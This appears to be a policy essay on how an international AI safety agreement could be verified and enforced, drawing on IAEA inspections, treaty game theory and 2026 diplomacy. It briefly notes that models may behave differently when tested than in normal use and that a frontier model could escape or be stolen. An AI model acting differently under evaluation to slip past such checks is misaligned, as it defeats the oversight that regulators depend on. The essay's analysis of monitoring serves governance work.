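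Several imperfect checks can detect many more violations than one. Three independent checks that each detect half of all violations would together detect about 88% of them. They would also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, an innocent member would have a 14% chance of setting off at least one. Checks are not really independent, however, if they all require the same government to grant access.

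**Staff interviews and whistleblowers** depend less on access to sites. A large training project needs many skilled people, and some of them will know its purpose, which is the hardest thing for an instrument to detect. Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq shows how much one well-placed insider can matter, although the disclosures came four years after inspections began. An agency could open a confidential reporting channel fairly quickly, but employees would also need protection from dismissal and prosecution. The channel would work best in open societies, so a lack of reports from a dictatorship would be weak evidence of compliance. Because reports might be mistaken or malicious, the agency should use them to decide where to look rather than as proof.

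### Why a test result is weaker evidence than a mass of plutonium

The remaining method, model evaluation, tests for dangerous capabilities, which are what an agency concerned with existential risk cares about most. Testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how often it succeeds. Firms and outside testers such as METR already do this. But these tests can show only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one.

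If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and the model never does anything dangerous, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar requests. The tester might also have missed a better way of asking, or the model might behave differently in a test than in normal use. A model's score also depends on the instructions, tools and time the tester gives it, whereas two laboratories that weigh the same plutonium should get nearly the same answer.

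*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. The paper considers AI safety too poorly understood for that, so it uses training compute as a proxy. Inspectors can measure compute, but a member could comply with the compute rule and still build a dangerous model.

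An agency can use evaluations sensibly if it treats dangerous and clean results differently. A dangerous result could trigger restrictions at once, since anyone can repeat the test. A clean result should only allow the developer to proceed to the next stage, with further tests as the model gains new tools or users. Nuclear inspectors do not need this kind of repeat test, because better software does not make plutonium more dangerous.

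Tests of released products can miss a firm's most capable system, because the firm may use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep pacing only if such a lag is short enough. The agency would therefore need access to models during training, or at least before a firm first uses them internally. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to host independent evaluators, which is a start, but evaluators working under a voluntary arrangement may have to leave when the firm objects.

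The IAEA's conversion times suggest how an AI agency could set its inspection schedule. A cluster of chips resembles low-enriched uranium, since its owner would need months to train a forbidden model on it. If a training run takes 90 days, monthly checks would find it no more than about a third of the way through. A trained model that has not passed its tests is closer to plutonium metal. Its owner could use it within hours, so monthly checks would be far too slow and the agency would have to monitor the weights' location continuously.

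### Private owners and secret work

The IAEA makes its agreements with states, although companies run many nuclear plants. Each state has to keep accounts of its nuclear material, and in the European Union, Euratom does much of this work. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to share equipment and schedule joint inspections, which saved the IAEA effort while still letting it reach its own conclusions. An AI agency could similarly let national regulators keep the records and audit those records itself.

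Compliance would be harder to check with AI, because the owner of the chips often rents them to others. A cloud company may have thousands of customers and know little about what they are computing, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant knows what is in its tanks. The agency would need information from both the cloud company and its largest customers. AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so the agency would probably have to recruit its inspectors from the companies they would inspect.

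Inspections can also expose secrets. In 2004 Brazil, which had given up its nuclear weapons ambitions, initially stopped IAEA inspectors from seeing the equipment at its Resende enrichment plant. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the inspectors found large parts of the plant hidden behind walls and coverings meant to protect commercial technology. The two sides reached an agreement later that year. A government can have legitimate reasons to block inspectors' view, so an agency cannot treat every obstruction as evidence of cheating.

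Countries with enrichment plants had worked on this conflict before. In the early 1980s, six of them (Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) designed a system that gave inspectors some access to the centrifuge halls. The visits had an element of surprise, but the rules limited what inspectors could learn about how the centrifuges worked.

Inspection is more dangerous for an AI firm, because someone who copies a file of weights has the finished model, whereas an inspector who glimpses a centrifuge still has to build one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a similar problem in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. One study found that the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive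 information. Equipment that monitors AI chips would be complex enough to raise the same problem.

There are three ways to limit the exposure. Inspectors could work only inside the data centre and take away only a yes-or-no answer. A device could report a mathematical fingerprint of a file, which identifies the file without revealing its contents. Or two rival states could design and examine the monitoring equipment together. The IAEA has experience with joint equipment, under procedures meant to keep its conclusions independent. The agency also needs to know that nobody has altered the data from its seals and cameras, and the host needs to know that outsiders cannot read it.

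Hatz reports Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and that key ideas in AI would leak even with similar protection. If rivals are stealing the ideas anyway, firms lose less by admitting inspectors. This argument is stronger for general methods than for model weights, which are a specific file that a firm can guard. A government that considers its own security better than its rival's will not accept the argument.

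Military computing is the hardest case. Safeguards agreements allow a state to withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as powering submarines, if it promises not to use the material in weapons during that time. A similar exemption for military data centres would leave a larger gap, because the same chips could train a forbidden model. Refusing any exemption could lead the most important states to stay out of the agreement. A compromise would let the agency count the chips at a military site and monitor its power use without seeing what the chips are computing, and would limit the total number of chips at such sites.

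### Would it work?

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, if AI development depends on thousands of specialized chips, verifying an agreement could be no harder than verifying nuclear arms control was, given enough preparation. Governments would have to develop hardware checks that protect secrets at an acceptable cost. They would also have to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly later.

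A comparison with uranium enrichment supports him. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center paper notes that centrifuge plants are much harder to detect than the older kind of enrichment plant because they are small, use little power and release little into the environment. A frontier data centre uses far more electricity than a centrifuge plant, and its chips come from a handful of factories. On this measure, AI facilities are easier for inspectors to find than bomb material.

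Critics reply that facilities are the wrong thing to look for. Hatz lists common objections, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private actors develop it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Stewart considers agreement on the threat necessary, and without it states would also be unlikely to open their most valuable sites to inspectors. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because it helps to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

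Both sides could be right about different violations. An undeclared gigawatt site would be very hard to hide, and the optimists' methods could find it today. An unauthorized computation at a declared site is a harder problem, and the doubters are right that nobody has demonstrated a solution. Two friendly governments could find out how much harder without waiting for a treaty, by running trials like these:

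- **Finding sites.** One team would receive satellite images and power data for a large region and search for data centres whose locations the organizers already knew. The result would show how small a site has to be before searchers start to miss it.
- **Checking use.** An operator would run a mixture of declared and undeclared jobs, and inspectors who did not know the mixture would have to identify the undeclared ones. If they found all of 29 undeclared jobs, the organizers could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was above 90%. They would need 59 legitimate jobs without a single false alarm to be equally confident that the false-alarm rate was below 5%.
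- **Protecting secrets.** Security experts would receive everything the inspectors took away and try to reconstruct the operator's models and data.
- **Testing models.** Several teams would independently test a model in which the organizers had hidden a harmless but measurable ability. Large differences in their results would mean that a treaty should not depend on a single test.

The IAEA similarly requires new equipment to pass formal tests of performance and tamper resistance before adopting it. For AI, the second and third trials matter most, and the same device has to pass both. Few governments would accept a system that could find undeclared jobs only by reading a firm's weights, and members would have little reason to trust one that protected every secret but missed most undeclared jobs. Operators should also repeat the trials with smaller clusters, since a method that works for 40,000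 chips might fail for 400, and 400 could be enough within a few years.

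## Find out which states would join, and why

Inspectors can work only in countries that let them in. No higher authority can make a government sign a treaty or stop it from leaving, so an agreement lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Treaty designers can use Barrett's work on these agreements to predict which states will join, and it gives them reason to be suspicious of long lists of signatories.

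### Why only four of the ten states would join

In the ten-state example, a unit of safety costs its buyer 10 and is worth 3 to every state. A simple version of the theory in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) fits this example. Each state first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

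Outsiders never buy. Three members would not buy either, because a unit costs 10 and is worth only 9 to the three of them together. With a fourth member, a unit is worth 12 to the group, so all four buy. Each of the four receives 12 and pays 10, for a net gain of 2, while each of the six outsiders receives 12 and pays nothing.

This membership is stable for two reasons:

1. If a member leaves, the other three stop buying. The state that left gets 0 instead of 2, so it does better to stay.
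2. If a fifth state joins, it receives 15 and pays 10, which leaves 5. It was getting 12 outside, so it does better to stay out.

The world gains 80 (4 × 2 plus 6 × 12), compared with 200 if all ten states bought. Every state would also rather be one of the six than one of the four, so negotiations could stall while each waits for others to sign.

Raising the stakes makes participation worse. The table keeps the cost at 10 and changes what a unit is worth to each state.

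| Value of a unit to each state | Members | World's gain | Possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 5 | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 | 20% |

When protection is more valuable, fewer states need to join a treaty to make providing it worthwhile for them, so more states can stay out and leave the work to the members. Nearly every state joins when a treaty achieves almost nothing. A treaty with 150 signatories may therefore be popular because it requires little that its members would not have done anyway.

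The members could try to keep all ten states in the treaty by threatening to cancel it if any state left. A state that believed the threat would stay, since leaving would give it 0 instead of 20. But once a state had left, the remaining nine would each get 17 by keeping the treaty and 0 by cancelling it. A state that expects them to keep it will leave and get 27.

The prediction is less pessimistic if states are playing an assurance game, in which each wants to hold back as long as the others do. The treaty then needs only a clause that delays its obligations until enough states have ratified it, so that no state risks holding back alone.

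### Trade penalties and side benefits

A state in the example saves 7 by not buying, so all ten states would join if staying out carried a penalty above 7, or if members alone received a benefit above 7.

Trade restrictions are the usual penalty for staying out of a treaty, and they work only once the treaty has enough members. Suppose trade between any two states is worth 2 to each. The treaty requires every member to buy a unit of safety and to stop trading with outsiders. A state that joins gains trade with the members but loses it with the states still outside.

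| Other states already in the treaty | Change in trade from joining | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6 | −13 |
| 6 | +6 | −1 |
| 7 | +10 | +3 |
| 9 | +18 | +11 |

A state does slightly better by staying out if six others have joined, but does better by joining if seven have. Each new member after that gives the rest more reason to join. If the treaty took effect only after eight states had ratified it, each of them would have seven partners, and the last two would then join too. The members would never have to use the trade ban, but the last two must believe they would impose it, even though it would cost each of the eight members 4 for as long as the last two stayed out.

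Side benefits have a different weakness, which is that they can reward states for holding out. Suppose four committed founders pay the other six states just over 7 each to join. Each founder pays about 10.5 and gains 18 from the six extra units, so its net result rises from 2 to about 9.5. The six states that held out finish with about 27 each. Every state can see this, so each has a reason to wait for an offer. This problem is smaller when the benefit is not cash but something that costs little to provide and that members can withhold from others, such as access to a shared testing laboratory.

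### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both methods. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly those used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members could not trade in these chemicals with non-members. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for substitutes. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

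The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from richer countries and had no trade penalty. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it had to consent to its next target. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. China and India had no limits.

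Trade penalties are only part of the explanation. Few companies made ozone-destroying chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. The US government also expected the phase-out to be worth its cost to Americans even if no other country took part, so its participation was never in much doubt. Cutting carbon emissions, by contrast, affected almost every industry, and a trade penalty would have been much harder to design because nearly all goods take energy to make.

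AI resembles the Kyoto case in how widely people use it, but its chips come from even fewer companies than the ozone chemicals did. A trade penalty is therefore feasible, at least while the chip supply remains that concentrated. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested a different penalty, arguing that countries should have to agree to a set of safety principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

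Judging by the table above, this would fail if only a few mid-sized economies shut out American AI models. They would deprive their own companies of the best products available, while the American firms could keep selling to everyone else. The European Union as a whole would be in a stronger position, but it would still have to accept a real loss to make the threat believable.

### How the nuclear bargain was reached

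The first attempt to control nuclear weapons would have required major concessions from every state. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

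Hatz cites one study that attributes the failure to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States would have given up its bombs but kept its knowledge of how to build them, while the Soviet Union would have lost the chance to learn, so joining was worse for Moscow than staying out.

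Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal took the opposite approach and began with the side benefits. It attracted members because they had to accept little more than checks on the help they received. It also spread skills and equipment that some governments later misused. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, combined benefits with a real obligation. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members renounced them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for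 this, and all five still have their weapons.

The exchange written into the treaty only partly explains why about 190 states joined. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They then pressured their allies. The United States had promised to defend West Germany and Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which reduced their need for their own bombs. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, to abandon work that could have led to a weapon.

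Many other members gave up weapons they had no realistic prospect of obtaining, and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not obtain them either. India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted the bomb badly enough to build one, never joined. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. As Barrett's theory would predict, the treaty by itself restrained states less than its long membership list suggests. But several countries that could have built a bomb did stay in the treaty, probably more because of the alliances than the reactors.

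Hatz describes an AI proposal that borrows from this history, "Chips for Peace", which dates from 2024 and is named after Eisenhower's programme. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. The sharing corresponds to the side benefit in the ten-state example, and the restriction to the trade penalty. The Indian reactor suggests a limit on what members should share. Advanced chips are a tempting reward for joining, but they also make the recipient more able to build a dangerous model, so access to finished and tested models would be a safer reward.

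### Why an AI bargain would be harder to reach

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let its leading powers keep their nuclear weapons. If the danger from AI is loss of control over the most capable systems, an agreement has to restrain the leaders, because they are building those systems. A treaty under which every country except the United States and China renounced frontier AI would leave the main source of the risk unrestrained, though it might still be useful because it would limit the number of places from which a model could escape or be stolen. Other countries would also have good reason to resent it. Hatz notes that a club of technologically advanced states risks creating or deepening global divisions, a criticism people have also made of the nuclear rules.

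Arms control between the superpowers is a better precedent for restraining the leading states. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences and to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Only two states had to agree, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The limits on missile defence lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

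States would also give up more by limiting AI than by renouncing the bomb. A country that renounced the bomb could still have reactors, whereas a limit on frontier models would restrict the product that companies want to sell. In the ten-state example, suppose that each state loses 25 instead of 10 by holding back, because it gives up valuable uses of AI. The treaty would then need nine members instead of four, since a unit of restraint is worth only 24 in total to eight members. Each of the nine would gain just 2, so a small mistake in estimating the benefits could lead them to abandon the treaty. A high capability threshold would help by leaving most uses of AI unrestricted.

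Allies also found it easier to give up the bomb because a superpower promised to protect them. A country that gives up its own frontier project might accept a promise of access to someone else's models, but the supplier could end that access overnight. The two leaders, the United States and China, have no protector, so each would have to rely on detecting the other's cheating in time.

Finally, AI has had no agreed equivalent of Hiroshima, as Röhrlich and Stewart both emphasize. This probably makes agreement harder, but the nuclear record shows that such an event is not enough. Baruch's plan failed within eighteen months of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the bomb did lead to a brief period between 1944 and 1951 when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme.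 The attack on Hugging Face may have had a similar but smaller effect, since world leaders were calling for an international institution about ten weeks later.

### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

Governments and the United Nations produced at least six agreements or appeals on AI in the second half of 2026. According to published accounts, none requires a state or a company to limit training or withhold a model.

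| Agreement or appeal | Governments behind it | Most demanding part |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 16 July | 29, including China | Setting up a new body in Shanghai |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20, plus the European Commission | An appeal for mandatory testing before release |
| US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, 25 September | 2 | A channel for communicating about incidents |
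| Paris Call, 9 November | 6 at launch | Developers' promise to let independent experts evaluate their models |
| San Francisco Declaration, mid-November | 10, including the United States | Reducing dependence on untrusted suppliers |
| Bridgetown appeal, 23 November | None yet; the UN Secretary-General made it | A framework with independent oversight within a year |

### The United States and China

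**The United States** has refused to accept multilateral rules on AI. In February 2025 it declined to sign the statement of an AI summit in Paris and gave no clear reason, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. Britain also declined, saying the text was too vague about governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," according to a former OECD official in IPS Journal.

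President Trump went further in November at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, as VOA reported. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue's next meeting is due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding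 during a crisis without requiring either country to slow its AI development.

The two presidents met again around the Shenzhen summit. Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted safeguards and would work together on rules, according to Arab 48's *الأمم المتحدة تدعو إلى رقابة دولية مستقلة على مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). This fits his attack on global regulation if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to a deal between two.

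US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Of everything they announced, this comes closest to requiring them to give up an advantage. An analyst at the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies, so keeping humans involved would sacrifice some of that speed. But the agreement isn't in any written statement, neither side has described a way to check it, and it covers the use of AI in war rather than the development of more capable models.

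**China** has focused on its own organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states. China says the organization will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, which does not commit its members to slower development. Guterres attended the signing, but the United States is not a member. The organization could become useful for training officials or agreeing on technical standards, neither of which requires countries to slow development. Members that wanted to limit frontier development could negotiate there with China but not with the United States, the other leader in AI.

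Pax Silica, an American-led group, has the opposite gap. Anews reports that its San Francisco Declaration is meant to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI and to diversify supply chains. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. If the Netherlands joined, the group would include both the leading chip designers and the only maker of the machines that print advanced chips.

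Such a group could impose a powerful trade penalty on countries that rejected safety rules, but its members have not agreed on any. Their working groups are meant to encourage innovation and the adoption of AI. China is also likely to see the group much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, while allowing some, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. It could offer to relax these controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, but that would give up part of the lead they are meant to protect.

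The small number of leaders makes an agreement easier in one respect. Suppose that only two of the ten states can build frontier AI, that each loses 10 by holding back, and that each one's restraint benefits every state by 6. Neither would hold back alone, since it would lose a net 4. If both hold back, each gains a net 2. If either quits, the other will too, so neither can benefit from the other's restraint without holding back itself.

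The other eight states would get 12 each without doing anything. If each of them gave up 2 to reward the leaders, all ten would have 10, and the leaders would have a much stronger reason to keep to the agreement. The example assumes that each leader can see what the other is doing and gains nothing by overtaking it, which the race models show is often untrue. But it suggests that countries without frontier developers could contribute more by offering the leaders secure markets or supplies, on the condition that both hold back, than by only signing the agreement.

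### The other governments and the United Nations

Finland and Norway launched the most direct appeal for an international agency. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members only to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

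Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA. President Alexander Stubb of Finland also prefers an IAEA-like body within the UN. But he told Politico he would leave other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. Støre would welcome the G7 or G20 taking up the subject because they are more focused. The two founders have evidently not settled where the agency would sit.

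The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds and testing rules to later negotiations, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also does not propose that anyone slow down. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Most of the countries that did sign have no leading frontier developer, so mandatory testing would cost their industries little. The Netherlands is unusual among the signatories because it makes chip-making machines. It could strengthen the call by linking exports of these machines to safety, but it has not promised to do so.

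The **Paris Call** contains more detailed promises. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the main ones:

- Developers will publish the known capabilities, limits and risks of their advanced models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them.
- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will put the results that are not sensitive into a public repository.
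- Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Clear liability could be the most expensive of these promises for the industry. A firm that had to pay for damage in every country would have a reason to delay a risky model, although no firm could pay for a catastrophe. But so far governments have only promised to clarify the rules, which they could do without making them stricter. Libnanews notes that the French announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties.

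The Paris Call also added little to the support for the earlier appeal. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed at the launch, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, and all except France had already supported the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Bessent joined the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Britain and Japan took part without signing that day. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain plans to give AI a prominent place in its G20 presidency in 2027.

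Seven companies attended, but ten signed, according to a list from the Canadian prime minister's office in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, so three of the main American developers have not made the promises. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The number of governments had tripled, which fits the theory's prediction that an agreement with light obligations will grow quickly.

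**The United Nations** has no frontier AI of its own to restrain, so it can only call for rules. Guterres called for global rules at a UN meeting in Geneva in July and warned that the window for effective safeguards was narrow, according to Africanews' *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation* (2026). Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that in his Barbados appeal he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight.

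Guterres also offered help to countries outside the race. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), a UN-supported network now has 27 centres that help countries build expertise in AI, and he has proposed a global fund for such work. These side benefits could attract many poorer members, but they would do little to attract the United States or China, which already have plenty of expertise. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the one-year deadline.

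A year is short but not impossible. The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal points out that governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering in 1989. These precedents suggest that governments can act quickly, but the countries that founded the energy agency were oil importers with a common problem, and none had to give up its most valuable technology to join.

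The same official describes a less encouraging precedent, the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States. An AI agreement that depended on an American president's signature could end the same way after the next election. Legislation by Congress would be harder to reverse, and a treaty approved by the Senate would at least start with wider support.

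### Making restraint conditional

The governments that want an agency could do more than appeal for one, even before Washington and Beijing are persuaded. They could sign a treaty that sets real limits on frontier training but takes effect only when states with, say, 90% of the world's frontier computing power have ratified it. Signing would commit them to almost nothing at first. The United States and China would learn exactly what the others would accept, and neither would have to fear being bound while its rival is free. If a government praised restraint but refused to sign even on these terms, the others would know that its support was not sincere.

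The condition has to be strict enough to include both leaders, which gives each a veto. Negotiators of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests faced the same choice and required ratification by 44 named states. Three decades later, the treaty is still not in force because several of those states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Most countries stopped testing anyway, but they had less to gain from another nuclear test than AI developers have from another model.

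An agency should therefore start work without waiting for that treaty. Incident reports and common tests are useful even with partial membership, and governments have already shown that they will sign up for them. Governments could adopt these measures now and keep the limits on training in a separate agreement, so that one leader's refusal does not block both.

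## Plan for violations: enforcement and the time available

A treaty's members need to know what will happen if one of them breaks it. IAEA inspectors can report a violation, but only governments can punish it severely, and they have often acted slowly or not at all. A response to an AI violation would have to be much faster, and the countries most capable of a serious violation could block punishment.

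### From a finding to a penalty

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of 35 states, takes two decisions to refer a case to the UN Security Council. It first finds a state in "non-compliance", then passes another resolution to report it (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

The IAEA's Statute does not define non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew (2023) describe long-running disputes about how serious a violation must be, and whether the Director General may withhold an inspector's report. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that the standard safeguards agreement at least sets a realistic burden of proof, because the Board can report a state if the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion to weapons. Refusal to cooperate can also count as non-compliance. An AI agency should copy both rules, because inspectors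 who cannot enter a data centre will rarely be able to prove what it was computing.

The Board's own penalties are mild, and even suspending a state's membership rights takes a two-thirds vote of the IAEA's General Conference. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Carlson counts six cases up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya were easy because their governments had already decided to disclose past violations. Iraq had just lost a war. The Council took no action against Syria.

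### North Korea, 1992–2006

North Korea first admitted inspectors under its safeguards agreement in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Within months, laboratory analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and was probably hiding some. The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported the country to the Security Council in April.

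In May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. In June 1994 the Board suspended most technical assistance, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the frozen plants for eight years. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, which monitoring at the plutonium plants could not reveal. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003.

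The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February. The Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until five days after North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

Better inspections would probably not have prevented North Korea's nuclear test, because governments did not act decisively on what they already knew. They had few good options. China did not want the country to collapse, and an attack on its nuclear plants could have led it to shell Seoul.

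### Iran, 2002–2026

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear plants. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation. Iran did not comply with most provisions of the Council's resolutions from 2006 to 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

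In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its enrichment programme, and the Council suspended its sanctions. Under the deal, if a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. This meant that no permanent member could use its veto to block the sanctions' return, though any of them could use it to end the relief.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese objections.

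By then, inspectors had lost track of Iran's uranium. On 12 June 2025 the Board had found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, according to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. According to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, the agency estimates that Iran retained about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. This would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

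A new war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September, 15 months after its finding, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

Later that month Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions. The vote was 11 to 2 with two abstentions, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports the same split on 27 October, when the Council voted on whether to discuss Iran. That motion passed because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

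The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. None of this proves that Iran has diverted the uranium.

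The two cases contain several different failures.

| Episode | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's hidden plutonium, 1992–93 | Worked within a year | No sanctions, then a negotiated freeze |
| North Korea's secret enrichment, to 2002 | Inspectors missed it | The freeze collapsed |
| North Korea's expulsion of inspectors, 2002–03 | No detection needed | No nuclear sanctions until the 2006 test |
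| Iran's undeclared plants, to 2002 | Inspectors missed them | Sanctions after four years |
| Iran's enriched uranium, since June 2025 | Lost after the attacks | Sanctions returned, but the veto blocked their monitors |

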